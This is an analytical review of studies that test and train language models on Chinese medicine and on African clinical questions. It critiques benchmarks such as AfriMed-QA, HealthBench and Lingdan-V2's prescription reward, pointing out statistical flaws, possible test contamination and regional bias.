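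However, people who practise and study Chinese medicine also describe their aims in biomedical terms. 周, 李 and colleagues (2025), in *代谢相关脂肪性肝病肝纤维化的中医药治疗进展*, review how herbal formulas may act against liver fibrosis in this disease, and two of them work in the liver department of a Chinese medicine hospital in Shanghai. *Mapping the global research output of Traditional Chinese Medicine* describes trials and patient records in which doctors gave Chinese remedies alongside biomedical drugs and judged the results by liver function, ultrasound and measures of fibrosis. Even *肝癖中医诊疗专家共识(2023)*, a Chinese medicine consensus with almost the same English title as the document ChatGLM4 received, equates the traditional disease *gan pi* with the biomedical diagnoses of simple fatty liver and fatty liver with inflammation.

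A doctor in a Chinese hospital could well write "prevent fibrosis" in a treatment plan. The fairest criticism of ChatGPT is that the prompt asked for Chinese medicine principles and it added something else. By that standard, though, the study's scoring is inconsistent, because it gave credit for patent medicines, exercise advice and follow-up tests, which the prompt didn't request either. ChatGPT scored zero for both patent medicines and acupuncture points, possibly because it answered the question as asked.

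In *DongYuan*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a system for digestive disorders to mix the two traditions by giving a Chinese and a biomedical diagnosis together. Part of its training used 12,800 pairs of answers, each containing a better and a worse answer. The better answers sensibly joined test results to syndrome differentiation, while the worse ones had a clearly wrong syndrome or a safety risk. Some of the phrasing that Wang and colleagues penalised might be acceptable here if the Chinese reasoning was sound.

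On this combined task, the general models GPT-5.2, Gemini-3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5 all scored between 59.9% and 60.6%, although their scores on basic Chinese medicine questions ranged from 58.2% for GPT-5.2 to 86.2% for Gemini-3. A Qwen model graded the diagnoses, and the scores may be close partly because its grading was coarse. Still, these results show no sign that the American-built models do worse when a task requires both Chinese and Western medicine.

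### Asking for each diagnosis separately

A study can avoid disputes over mixed phrases by giving Chinese medicine and biomedicine separate lines on the form. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* did this with 60 outpatient cases, chosen from 349 that its team had collected from 62 hospitals. The original records contain laboratory tests, scans, and both a Chinese and a biomedical diagnosis, which is good evidence that practitioners use the two systems together.

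Sixteen models wrote a report on every case, and 60 practising Chinese medicine physicians wrote reports on six cases each. Five senior specialists, who didn't know who had written each report, scored them from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including the biomedical diagnosis, the Chinese medicine diagnosis, the syndrome and the prescription. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.67 points higher than the physicians, and Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 each averaged 0.63 higher. DeepSeek-R1 beat the physicians' average on 58 of the 60 cases, and GPT-5 did so on 55.

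These results don't show that the models practise Chinese medicine better than doctors do. The models' largest leads were in medical advice and in instructions for taking the medicine, where longer answers have an advantage. The models also tended to prescribe more herbs than the physicians, in larger total amounts. The physicians wrote briefly and often planned to adjust the prescription at the next visit, which a model answering once can't do. The blinding wasn't secure either. Gemini sometimes left bits of English reasoning in its Chinese reports and added notes such as "for reference only", so an attentive specialist could have guessed that a machine had written them.

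The study also describes errors that a count of mixed phrases would miss. In a case of chronic kidney disease, GPT-5 added atrial fibrillation and a history of anticoagulant treatment, which the study classes as hallucinations. Both are biomedical terms in a biomedical diagnosis, so they don't mix the two traditions, but a doctor who believed them might change the patient's drugs. BianCang, a model tuned on Chinese medicine, gave *feiwei*, a lung disorder, as its Chinese diagnosis in 42 of the 60 cases, including those of the kidney patient and a woman whose breast cancer had spread. This diagnosis belongs entirely to Chinese medicine, but it was no use to either patient.

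### Acupuncture points chosen by syndrome or by nerve

An acupuncturist can choose points for reasons from Chinese or Western medicine. One might needle LV3, a point on the foot, because the patient has stagnant liver qi, or GB30, a point in the buttock, because it lies close to the sciatic nerve. Liu and Guo (2026) gave credit for both kinds of reasons in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Physician-Generated Acupuncture Treatment Protocols*.

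The researchers took 14 published cases from an English-language journal, translated them into Chinese, and asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek-V3 for a set of acupuncture points for each case in both languages. They name the ChatGPT model as GPT-5 and date the prompts to July 2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, so either the model name or the date must be wrong. Ten senior physicians from a Chinese medicine hospital rated these answers and the treatments in the original reports from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, without knowing the source of each. The table gives scores for the two criteria most relevant to the mixing of Western concepts into answers, and the average of all seven.

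| Source of the points | Choice by syndrome | Choice by nerves and muscles | Average of seven criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, prompt in English | 3.31 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| DeepSeek, prompt in Chinese | 3.34 | 3.26 | 3.40 |
| ChatGPT, prompt in Chinese | 3.44 | 3.20 | 3.35 |
| ChatGPT, prompt in English | 3.22 | 3.14 | 3.32 |
| Published treatment | 3.02 | 3.04 | 3.19 |

If English prompts pull models towards biomedicine, the effect is too weak to see clearly in these ratings. It should make English answers worse on syndromes and better on nerves. DeepSeek's scores fit that pattern, but the differences are only 0.02 and 0.11 points. ChatGPT's English answers did slightly worse on both.

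Liu and Guo conclude that DeepSeek performs better in Chinese and ChatGPT in English, and attribute this to training data. But in their own averages, DeepSeek scored very slightly higher in English and ChatGPT very slightly higher in Chinese. The conclusion seems to rest mostly on one criterion, the choice of points near the site of the symptom, where ChatGPT scored 3.79 in English and 3.59 in Chinese.

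Changing the language changed which points ChatGPT chose. Its English and Chinese answers listed about 11 points each and shared an average of 4.6. When Liu and Guo repeated a prompt in the same language, the two answers shared 7.7 points in English and 6.3 in Chinese. DeepSeek's answers shared 6.2 points across languages, a little below the 6.6 and 7.7 for same-language repeats. A patient who asked either model twice in the same language would get a noticeably different list, though the physicians' ratings suggest the lists were about equally good.

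The published treatments scored lowest on five of the seven criteria. Liu and Guo suggest that experienced doctors rely on knowledge they can't fully put into words. A simpler possible explanation is that the models listed 10 to 13 points per patient, and a long list is more likely to include something that satisfies each criterion. Comparing scores with the number of points in each treatment would test this.

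The significance tests also don't show whether the models would do as well on other patients. Liu and Guo averaged each physician's ratings over the 14 cases before testing for differences, so the tests address only whether other physicians would rate these same cases similarly. Adding physicians would make the ratings more precise but wouldn't solve this problem. With a single case, for example, even a thousand raters couldn't tell a model that understands acupuncture from one that happened to know how to treat that patient's complaint.

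## African clinical questions: regional differences within biomedicine

A model can favour one region's medicine even when no traditional medicine is involved. Biomedical doctors in Boston and Kampala share a theory of disease, but they see different illnesses and have different tests and drugs. A model trained mostly on American and European text could easily answer as if the question came from a Boston clinic.

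The best-known evidence of this bias comes from AfriMed-QA, a large set of African medical questions. Most models scored lower on it than on American exam questions, but the gap is usually small and has several possible causes besides region.

### The same fever in Boston and Kampala

Take an invented patient, a man of thirty who has had a fever, headache and aching muscles for three days in January.

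| | Boston | Kampala |
|---|---|---|
| Likely cause | Influenza or another respiratory virus | Malaria is high on the list |
| First test | Nasal swab for influenza and Covid-19 | Finger-prick test for malaria |
| Usual treatment if positive | Rest and paracetamol, or oseltamivir if he is at high risk | Artemether-lumefantrine |

A doctor who moved from Boston to Kampala would advise a patient with a fever differently without changing her medical theory. If a man in Kampala asks a chatbot about his fever without saying where he lives, and it tells him to rest because he probably has flu, he may lose days in which malaria can become fatal.

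A positive test result is also more likely to be right where the disease is more common. Suppose that 3,000 of every 10,000 such patients in Kampala have malaria, compared with one in Boston, and that the test gives the right result for 95% of people with malaria and 95% of people without it. In Kampala, 2,850 people with malaria and 350 without it would test positive, so a positive result would be right 89% of the time. In Boston, about 500 people without malaria would test positive and at most one with it, so a positive result would be right only 0.2% of the time.

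Local data on how likely each diagnosis is can be hard to find. *Aletheia* (2026), a small diagnostic model from Uganda, uses estimates based on its developers' own clinical knowledge, because they had no data from a suitable group of patients. *IyàwóBench* (2026) tests how well models triage patients with fever in Nigerian primary care.

### The gap between African and American questions

AfriMed-QA has 15,275 questions in English from 621 contributors at over 60 medical schools. About 4,000 are multiple-choice questions, mostly from professors, and about 1,200 require a short written answer. The other 10,000 or so are health questions that contributors made up in response to a described situation, such as a roommate with stomach pain. The questions come from 16 countries, including the Philippines, the United States and Australia, but 92% come from Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Ghana.

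Nimo et al. tested 30 models, none newer than 2024. GPT-4o did best on the professors' multiple-choice questions, scoring 79.3%, but it scored 88.1% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American licensing exam. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77.7% on the professors' questions and 83.3% on MedQA.

They conclude that models clearly do worse on the African questions. But among the 29 models with both scores, the median gap was only 1.6 points, and eight models did better on the African questions. Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, had the largest gap, at 15.6 points. It scored 17.3% on the African questions, below the roughly 21% expected from guessing, so it probably often failed to answer in the required format.

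The gap was generally wider for the strongest models, and there are ordinary explanations for that. MedQA had been public for years, so the models may have trained on its questions, whereas AfriMed-QA was new. Any mistakes in the African answer key would also lower strong models' scores the most, because these models would otherwise have got those questions right.

Models in the study did better on questions that mention an African place than on those that don't, which makes regional bias look less likely as the main cause. Nimo et al. call this result counter-intuitive and point out that trainees, not professors, wrote most of the questions with place names, so those questions may be easier.

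Clinicians also rated the models' answers for correctness from 1 to 5 and marked which questions needed African expertise. GPT-4o averaged 4.72 on all questions and 4.76 on those that needed African expertise. Among the ten models with more than 100 ratings on such questions, average ratings ranged from 2% lower to 3% higher than on all questions.

Answers to the made-up health questions seemed to lack local detail. Members of the public rated them between 3.9 and 4.5 out of 5 for relevance, depending on the model, but only 1.2 to 1.9 for reflecting the African context. Not every answer needs local detail, since advice such as which foods to avoid with a stomach ulcer may be much the same in Lagos and London.

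### Countries and specialties

Scores differed more between African countries than between Africa and America. GPT-4o scored 87% on questions from Kenya, 85% on those from Malawi, 82% for Ghana, 73% for Nigeria and 70% for South Africa.

These differences are weak evidence about the countries themselves. All 54 South African questions are about paediatrics, and with so few questions, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's score runs from about 58% to 82%. Pathology, paediatrics, and obstetrics and gynaecology, three specialties in which the models did badly, make up 58% of Nigeria's questions but 23% of Ghana's. But the mix of specialties can't explain everything, because more than a third of Kenya's questions are about obstetrics and gynaecology, and the models did best on Kenya's questions overall.

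The published average for Nigeria, 48%, is also wrong, because the twelve scores in Nimo et al.'s table average 56%. One of those scores, 26% for Llama 3 405B, must be a mistake too, because the model would need about 70% on the Nigerian questions to reach its overall score of 76%. Replacing the 26% with 70% raises Nigeria's average to 59%, close to South Africa's 57%.

Models did better in specialties such as rheumatology and kidney medicine than in surgery, pathology, paediatrics, infectious disease, and obstetrics and gynaecology. The second group includes much of the care that poorer countries need most. Regional bias could explain the weak scores on infectious disease, since infections vary so much by place. It less easily explains the weak scores on pathology, since a tumour looks much the same under a microscope anywhere. Testing the same models on American questions from each specialty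 would show whether these subjects are hard for them regardless of region.

### Does biomedical tuning make a model worse?

Nimo et al. also found that models tuned on biomedicine did worse than general models of similar size. The table compares some of the models with 7, 8 or 70 billion parameters.

| Model | Tuned on biomedicine | African questions (%) | American questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
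| Llama 3 70B | No | 73.8 | 78.1 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | Yes | 66.6 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 61.9 | 62.7 |
| JSL MedLlama 8B | Yes | 57.3 | 60.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | No | 47.2 | 49.7 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | Yes | 45.0 | 46.7 |
| Meditron 7B | Yes | 51.0 | 53.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | No | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| BioMistral 7B | Yes | 44.0 | 45.6 |

The pattern has exceptions. JSL MedLlama beat Llama 3 8B by ten points, and Meditron beat both Llama 3 8B and Mistral.

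Nimo et al. suggest two explanations. One is that the open biomedical models were small, which helps explain why they rank low among all 30 models, but not why OpenBioLLM 70B scored lower than a general model of the same size. The other is that biomedical models fit the quirks of their training data too closely, which makes them less adaptable to African questions. If so, their scores should fall more than general models' scores when the questions change from American to African. Their scores mostly fell by about as much, and OpenBioLLM 70B scored eight points higher on the African questions than on the American ones.

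A model's age probably affects its score. Llama 3.1 8B scored almost 15 points higher than Llama 3 8B, about twice the gap between Llama 3 70B and OpenBioLLM 70B. Instruction tuning may explain part of that difference, since the study lists the older Llama as a pretrained model and the newer one as instruction-tuned. Still, many biomedical models are built on older general models, so comparing them with the latest general model partly measures progress in general models.

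Some of OpenBioLLM's low scores may come from the test setup. Its 70-billion-parameter version scored 58.6% on MedQA here, but Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) gives 78.2%, a figure taken from OpenBioLLM's developers. When Nimo et al. used a prompt that cast the model as an experienced doctor in Africa, their marking program couldn't read 153 answers from this version and 456 from the smaller OpenBioLLM, but only 8 from Llama 3 70B. Correct answers could have lost marks this way.

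By contrast, Google's biomedical model, MedGemma, outscored Gemma 3, the general model it builds on. On AfriMed-QA, the 27-billion-parameter version scored 84% to Gemma 3's 72%, and the 4-billion-parameter version scored 52% to 48%. But Google used only 25 AfriMed-QA questions, so the larger version gained three questions and the smaller one gained one. Google had also trained MedGemma on 1,003 other questions from the same dataset. The larger gains on MedQA, about 13 points over 1,273 questions, are better evidence that biomedical tuning can help with exams.

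Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes a comparison in *Nature Medicine* in which newer general models, such as Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, beat specialist medical tools. OpenEvidence, which makes one of those tools, objected that models had already seen the benchmark questions. It also objected to the scoring of HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test.

### The Kenyan critique of HealthBench

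HealthBench has 5,000 conversations about health, most written by a model. For each one, physicians listed what a good reply should or shouldn't do, and another model checks the reply against that list. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries took part.

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* that these lists rest on expert opinion instead of the strongest clinical evidence. A physician may reward a local or personal habit, and the grading model can add its own biases. They argue that the problem is worse for poorer countries because HealthBench has little on neglected tropical diseases and some of its criteria conflict with local guidelines.

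They propose tying each criterion to a clinical guideline and recording the guideline's version. Criteria with better evidence would count for more, and local conditions could override a general rule. For example, if a guideline recommends a scan that a rural clinic can't provide, a reply might earn full marks for suggesting the best available alternative. Developers would use these scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, and later add data on patient outcomes.

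As Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Mutisya and colleagues didn't run any models. Their paper therefore doesn't show that HealthBench ranks models wrongly for Africa, or that training on guidelines would produce better advice.

Other work supports part of the critique. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) checked all 5,000 HealthBench conversations against Japanese practice. Some criteria require the phone number of an American or Russian suicide hotline, which would not help someone in Japan. Other items, such as advice on vaccines before travel, fit Japan without changes.

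The objection about expert opinion looks weaker, at least for HealthBench Professional, a newer version. *Position* (2026) compared the benchmark's criteria with authoritative guidelines, using a model and some manual checks. The guidelines directly supported 881 of the 985 clinical criteria (89%) and contradicted 28. But the regional objection remains, because a criterion can match an American guideline and still be wrong for Kampala.

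Guidelines have regional biases too. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) uses 82 pairs of American and international editions of *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for doctors, to test whether models notice regional differences. Pairing editions is a good way to isolate region, but both editions mostly describe care in rich countries. A developer who used local guidelines would have to decide which ones apply. *Beyond the Benchmark*, from Qhala, the Nairobi company where several of the critics work, cites a study that found over 90 in use in Kenya.

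The same group has started developing its own test, described in *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care* (2025). Gemini wrote thousands of questions in English and Swahili from Kenya's national guidelines, and Kenyan physicians refined them. The group reports large performance gaps in early results.

Results from Kenya are more encouraging. *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* reviewed 1,469 records from 16 clinics that used a model to advise staff. The model's advice on managing patients agreed with local guidelines in 99% of records, but reviewers found harmful advice in 7.8%, so agreement with guidelines does not guarantee safety. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes*, five models scored higher than Kenyan clinicians in 9 of 11 areas,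 including agreement with guidelines.

### Adding cultural details that shouldn't matter

A model can also make the opposite mistake and change its answer because of a medically irrelevant detail. *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs* (January 2026) tested this with 150 MedQA questions, using a model to add details about three groups: Indigenous Canadians, Middle Eastern Muslims and Southeast Asians.

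Each question had three versions per group. The first changed only the patient's identity, for example to "a 31-year-old Muslim man from a Middle Eastern city". The second added only a situation, such as symptoms that began during evening prayer at a mosque. The third did both. A clinician checked that the correct answer stayed the same. As a control, the researchers added a neutral sentence saying the patient had arrived with a family member and shown ID. The originals, the group versions and the controls totaled 1,650 questions.

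The table shows how accuracy changed from the neutral version, averaged over the three groups, when the models gave only the letter of their answer.

| Model | Neutral version (%) | Identity only (points) | Situation only (points) | Both (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.0 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −7.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7 | −0.2 | +0.3 | −4.2 |
| MedGemma 27B | 72.7 | −3.1 | −1.8 | −3.8 |
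| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7 | −0.7 | +0.7 | −2.7 |
| MedGemma 4B | 52.7 | −0.7 | +0.8 | −2.3 |

Adding only an identity label lowered four of the five models' scores by less than one point. Adding only a situation made about as little difference, but adding both clearly lowered scores.

The researchers conclude that models are more sensitive to identity labels than to situations. This conclusion comes partly from comparing the results with the original questions instead of the neutral ones. Llama scored 4.7 points lower with an identity label than on the original questions, but adding the neutral sentence alone lowered its score by 4 points. Even compared with the original questions, GPT-5.2's and DeepSeek-R1's scores fell much more with an identity label and a situation together than with an identity label alone.

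They also support the conclusion by counting explanations that refer to culture and end in a wrong answer. For DeepSeek-R1, they report 193 such cases with identity labels alone. But the model's published accuracy on those questions implies only about 28 wrong answers in total, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

The combined effect may not be entirely cultural either, because the combined version adds two details while the neutral version adds one sentence. A control with two neutral details would show how much of the loss comes from the extra distraction. Exam writers also tend to include a patient's origin or habits for a reason, so a model that has learned from exams may treat them as clues. The researchers did find cases where a model assumed, without evidence, that a disease was more common in the patient's group or blamed a diet that the question never mentioned.

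Asking for a short explanation before the answer helped some models. The loss from both details fell to 2.7 points for GPT-5.2 and 0.6 for MedGemma 27B, but stayed at 6.8 for DeepSeek-R1 and rose to 4.5 for MedGemma 4B. These figures are less certain because four of the models have identical scores on the original and neutral questions, with no changed answers. The neutral sentence changed every model's score when the models answered with only a letter, so the researchers may have copied one set of results into both columns.

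### When should a local detail change the answer?

A model scores well in the cultural cue experiment by ignoring details about the patient, but diagnosing the man with a fever in Kampala requires using them. *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases* (2024) found that models diagnosed these diseases better when the prompt included the patient's location and risk factors as well as symptoms. Instructing a model to ignore where patients come from might improve its score in the cultural cue experiment but make its diagnoses of tropical and infectious diseases worse.

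No fixed list of relevant details would solve this, because the same detail can matter for one clinical question and not another. Fasting for Ramadan doesn't affect how to set a broken wrist, but it matters a great deal if the patient takes insulin. Southeast Asian ancestry shouldn't affect a diagnosis of appendicitis, but a doctor should consider a genetic test before prescribing the epilepsy drug carbamazepine to a patient with that ancestry, because a variant that raises the risk of a severe skin reaction is more common in some Asian populations.

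A model can also infer the wrong fact from a label. A man born in Boston to Ugandan parents has about the same risk of malaria as his neighbours unless he has travelled, while a white American who has spent the past month in Kampala has a much higher risk. To assess a fever, the model needs to know where the patient has been, and should ask if the question doesn't include this.

In a fair test, a change of place would change the correct answer to half of the questions, as it does for the fever, and the added detail would make no difference to the other half. Such a test would detect both models that ignore every detail and models that change their answer in response to any detail.

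## Training models further on Chinese medicine

Training a general model further on Chinese medicine raises its scores on Chinese medicine tests, even when the model already does well on them. In *Lingdan-V2*, Hua, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write herbal prescriptions. It scored 37.0 out of 100 for matching physicians' prescriptions, compared with 32.3 for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

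Nobody knows yet whether further training on Chinese medicine reduces drift towards biomedicine. Neither Hua and colleagues nor the developers of four similar systems measured drift before and after training. There is some evidence that further training can damage abilities a model already had.

### From hospital records to prescriptions

Lingdan-V2 is a family of three models built on Alibaba's Qwen3, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. All three went through the same three stages of training.

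The first stage was continued pretraining on 16.62 billion tokens. Records of patients' care over time made up 63% of this text, and public general and medical text another 22%. Classical texts and modern books on Chinese medicine made up only 2.3%, about half as much as material derived from benchmarks (4.3%). The model therefore learned mostly from clinical records, which contain laboratory results, drugs and diagnoses, so this stage probably taught it some biomedicine too. A model that learns to predict records in which doctors use both Chinese medicine and biomedicine could end up mixing the two more often.

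The second stage was supervised fine-tuning on 7.73 million examples. Nearly nine in ten were plain questions with direct answers. Others contained step-by-step reasoning that larger models had written for Lingdan to imitate.

The third stage was reinforcement learning on 24,212 patient cases. The team produced 9,849 of these by expanding a set of cases from five physicians, and the other 14,363 came from one specialist in digestive disorders. For each case, the model wrote eight prescriptions, and a program scored each one by comparing it with the physician's. Training then made the model more likely to write the prescriptions that scored above average and less likely to write those that scored below.

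### Scoring a prescription

The main part of the reward is the herb-level F1 score:

$$\text{F1} = \frac{2m}{p + r}$$

Here *p* is the number of herbs in the model's prescription, *r* the number in the physician's, and *m* the number that appear in both. Suppose a physician treats the tired woman with loose stools with eight herbs: codonopsis, white atractylodes, poria, liquorice, tangerine peel, pinellia, coix seed and Chinese yam. Three invented answers would score as follows:

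| Model's prescription | Herbs | Matches | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codonopsis, white atractylodes, poria, liquorice | 4 | 4 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| Ginseng, white atractylodes, poria, liquorice | 4 | 3 | 6/12 = 0.50 |
| The first four, plus tangerine peel, pinellia, astragalus and dried ginger | 8 | 6 | 12/16 = 0.75 |

The full reward is 0.9 times the F1 score, plus 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer, minus a penalty if the answer is very long. The third prescription would earn 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 = 0.775. If the eight answers to this case averaged 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, it would be 1.75 standard deviations above average, and training would make it more likely. The second would earn 0.55 and become less likely, although practitioners often swap codonopsis for ginseng in this formula. (The program has a dictionary of herb names that match, but the two are different plants.)

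The reward ignores doses. It also has no term for safety, so a wrong herb costs the same whether it is harmless or poisonous.

F1 also favours longer lists. Adding a herb raises the expected F1 whenever the herb's chance of matching is more than half the current score. At an F1 of 0.35, that means any chance above 17.5%. Liquorice is so common in Chinese prescriptions that a model would usually raise its score by adding it without using any information about the patient.

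### What each stage added

Hua and colleagues tested the models on LingLan, their own benchmark, and on 4,348 private hospital cases of digestive disorders. The overall score below is the average of 16 LingLan measures, including exam questions, extraction of facts from records, and prescriptions.

| Size and test | Untuned Qwen3 | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
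| 4B, overall | 55.9 | 63.1 | 63.4 |
| 8B, overall | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.7 |
| 14B, overall | 60.8 | 65.3 | 67.1 |
| 4B, prescription F1 | 26.8 | 30.1 | 36.2 |
| 8B, prescription F1 | 28.2 | 29.8 | 34.5 |
| 14B, prescription F1 | 29.8 | 30.9 | 37.0 |
| 4B, prescription F1 on hospital cases | 30.7 | 33.7 | 52.7 |
| 8B, prescription F1 on hospital cases | 34.2 | 34.2 | 50.7 |
| 14B, prescription F1 on hospital cases | 33.3 | 35.1 | 52.8 |

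Continued pretraining and fine-tuning, the first two stages, produced most of the overall gain, but reinforcement learning produced most of the gain in prescriptions. The first two stages together raised the 14B model's prescription score on LingLan by only 1.1 points. There are no results after continued pretraining alone, so the separate effect of its 16.62 billion tokens is unknown.

Model size mattered little for prescriptions. After all three training stages, even the 4B Lingdan model scored higher than every outside model in the comparison, the best of which was Qwen3-235B at 32.7. But the large models still did better on licensing questions, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 95.0% and the 14B Lingdan scored 91.7%.

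Lingdan beat DeepSeek-R1 mostly because it prescribed more herbs. About the same share of each model's herbs matched the physician's (36.6% for Lingdan and 35.7% for DeepSeek-R1), but Lingdan's longer prescriptions included 38.9% of the physician's herbs, compared with 30.6% for DeepSeek-R1.

The model may also have scored higher because its training data overlapped with the test. Hua and colleagues list MTCMB and several collections of exam questions among their training sources. LingLan isn't on the list, but it has a licensing exam section, and old exam questions turn up in many collections. The team describes removing duplicates from the training data but doesn't mention checking it against the test. The team's collection of physicians' cases could also overlap with the test's cases.

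### Did the model learn the patients or the doctor?

The jump on the hospital cases is the most impressive result. During reinforcement learning, the 14B model went from listing roughly half as many herbs as the physician to listing slightly more. The share of the physician's herbs that it listed doubled, from 27.1% to 55.4%, while the share of its own herbs that the physician had also used barely changed, from 52.0% to 51.8%.

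Padding a prescription with random herbs would have lowered the first figure, so the model learned which herbs these doctors use, but it may have learned less about which patients need them. A specialist in digestive complaints probably has a dozen favourite herbs, and a model could score well by listing them for every patient. The paper doesn't say whether the specialist who supplied the training cases also wrote the test prescriptions. If the same specialist did both, that would help explain why the 14B model gained 17.7 points here and only 6.1 on LingLan.

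Hua and colleagues could check this by assigning the specialist's most common herbs to every patient in the test and computing the F1 score. If that fixed prescription scored 45, most of the 52.8 would depend little on the individual patient.

Other results suggest that the model learned more than a list. When scoring accepted synonyms, the 14B model achieved an F1 score of 24.2 for naming syndromes, compared with 18.8 for the untuned Qwen3. Dose accuracy improved less consistently. On the hospital cases, reinforcement learning reduced the average dose error for the 4B and 14B models but slightly increased it for the 8B model.

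### Twenty physicians were harder to learn from than one

Before choosing their final training cases, Hua and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with cases from 1, 5, 10 and 20 physicians. The more physicians they included, the less the reward improved. In four more runs using the 4B model, with 10 physicians and different training settings, the reward fluctuated without lasting improvement.

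Hua and colleagues attribute this to physicians treating similar patients differently, which gives the model conflicting targets. To illustrate the possible effect, suppose every physician prescribes eight herbs for the same kind of patient, any two physicians share four of them, and the model can't tell whose case it has. If it copies one physician exactly, it scores 1.0 on that physician's cases and 0.5 on everyone else's. Its average score would fall from 1.0 with one physician to 0.6 with five and about 0.53 with twenty, even though its prescriptions would be no worse medically.

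Other evidence points to real disagreement among physicians. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, physicians agreed with one another less than the models did on the syndrome, herbs and prescription.

The final model learned to prescribe from six people, the five physicians and the digestive specialist, although more than 40 had contributed cases. Using only six made the reward steadier, but it also made their habits the standard for a correct answer. Hua and colleagues report only the reward during training for the different groups, not test scores, so it isn't clear that the model trained on one physician would have prescribed better for other physicians' patients. A fairer reward might compare each answer with several physicians' prescriptions for the same patient and score it by the closest match.

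### A matching prescription may not be a better one

In the same study, the specialists preferred DeepSeek-R1's reports to the physicians', but the models as a group prescribed differently from the physicians. The share of prescriptions containing liquorice was 26 percentage points higher for the models than for the physicians, and the gap was 22 points for codonopsis and 17.5 for poria. The models also gave much larger doses of bupleurum root, by 7.6 grams on average. Either the specialists valued qualities that a herb-by-herb comparison doesn't measure, or they didn't examine the herbs closely.

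Neither measure shows whether patients got better. Hua and colleagues' reward counts the physician's prescription as correct whether or not the patient improved. Li and colleagues trained the DongYuan system for digestive disorders using records of patients who had recovered. This filter is sensible, but many stomach complaints clear up without treatment, so recovery doesn't prove that the prescription worked.

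### Three other ways to adapt a model

Cheng and colleagues made ZhiMingTang-M1 by fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1 on reasoning it had generated. *TianHui* (Yin, He and colleagues, 2025) trained a smaller model on Chinese medicine texts and tasks. *BenCao* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used instructions, reference texts and outside tools without retraining a model.

| System | Base model | Test | Base (%) | Adapted (%) |
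|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZhiMingTang-M1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Practitioner exam | 89.0 | 96.3 |
| TianHui | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Diagnosis of patient cases | Below 70 | 75.4 |
| BenCao | GPT-4o | Type of body constitution | 52.9 | 63.4 |

The tests differ, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable.

To train ZhiMingTang-M1, Cheng and colleagues took 384,807 questions and answers from 18 textbooks and 1,601 mock exams and divided them into batches. The model wrote its reasoning and an answer for each question in the first batch, and the team kept the reasoning only if the answer was right. Medical experts wrote the reasoning for questions the model kept getting wrong. The team then fine-tuned the original model on everything kept so far, used the improved model on the next batch, and repeated the process until they had gone through every batch.

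A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. On a question with five options, a model that guesses has a 59% chance of being right at least once in four tries, and its invented explanation would then go into the training data. Such explanations matter more for a patient who reads them than for exam scores.

The same training data helped weak models far more than strong ones. Qwen3-8B rose from 66.5% to 82.9%, but Qwen3-32B only from 85.0% to 88.2%. DeepSeek-R1 and most of the other base models could already pass the exam comfortably. Qwen models had also led the licensing tests in TCMQA without any special training. These gains may therefore be a poor guide to what training would do for a tradition that the base model has learned little about.

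To show that ZhiMingTang-M1 had learned Chinese medicine, Cheng and colleagues print one question that it got right and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong. The question is which test most often confirms epidemic meningitis. DeepSeek-R1 chose a culture of the spinal fluid, and ZhiMingTang-M1 chose a smear from the spots on the skin, which was correct according to the answer key. They attribute DeepSeek-R1's error to a lack of knowledge of Chinese medicine, but this is a biomedical question. The practitioner exam has a biomedical part, and about a tenth of the training questions are about infectious diseases. A higher exam score can therefore come partly from learning biomedicine or which answers the examiners prefer.

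Yin and colleagues built **TianHui** using about a gigabyte of text for continued pretraining and 611,312 questions and answers for fine-tuning. It scored 81.1% on exam questions. They give the base model's scores only in charts but state that it scored below 80% on these questions, so the gain could be anything above about one point. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on their own data, its score on their exam rose from 75.6% to 86.3%.

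Yin and colleagues drew TianHui's training and test questions at random from the same sources, so nearly identical questions about the same herb could easily have ended up in both sets. They suspect that a rival model, TCMChat, scored high on some tasks because it was trained on the test data, and the same caution should apply to TianHui's scores.

They also deleted the parts on modern medicine from the public datasets they used for pretraining. Lingdan's team, by contrast, trained mostly on hospital records. To test whether removing biomedicine from the training text reduces drift, somebody would need to train the same base model both ways and count each version's biomedical answers to Chinese medicine questions.

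Xie and colleagues built **BenCao** by giving ChatGPT the role of a senior Chinese medicine physician, more than 1,000 classical and modern texts to consult, and instructions for four situations, such as teaching theory or advising on mild complaints. The instructions tell the model to reason from symptoms to syndrome to treatment principle, and to ask questions when it has too little information. Three licensed physicians criticised its answers in plain language, and the team revised the instructions accordingly.

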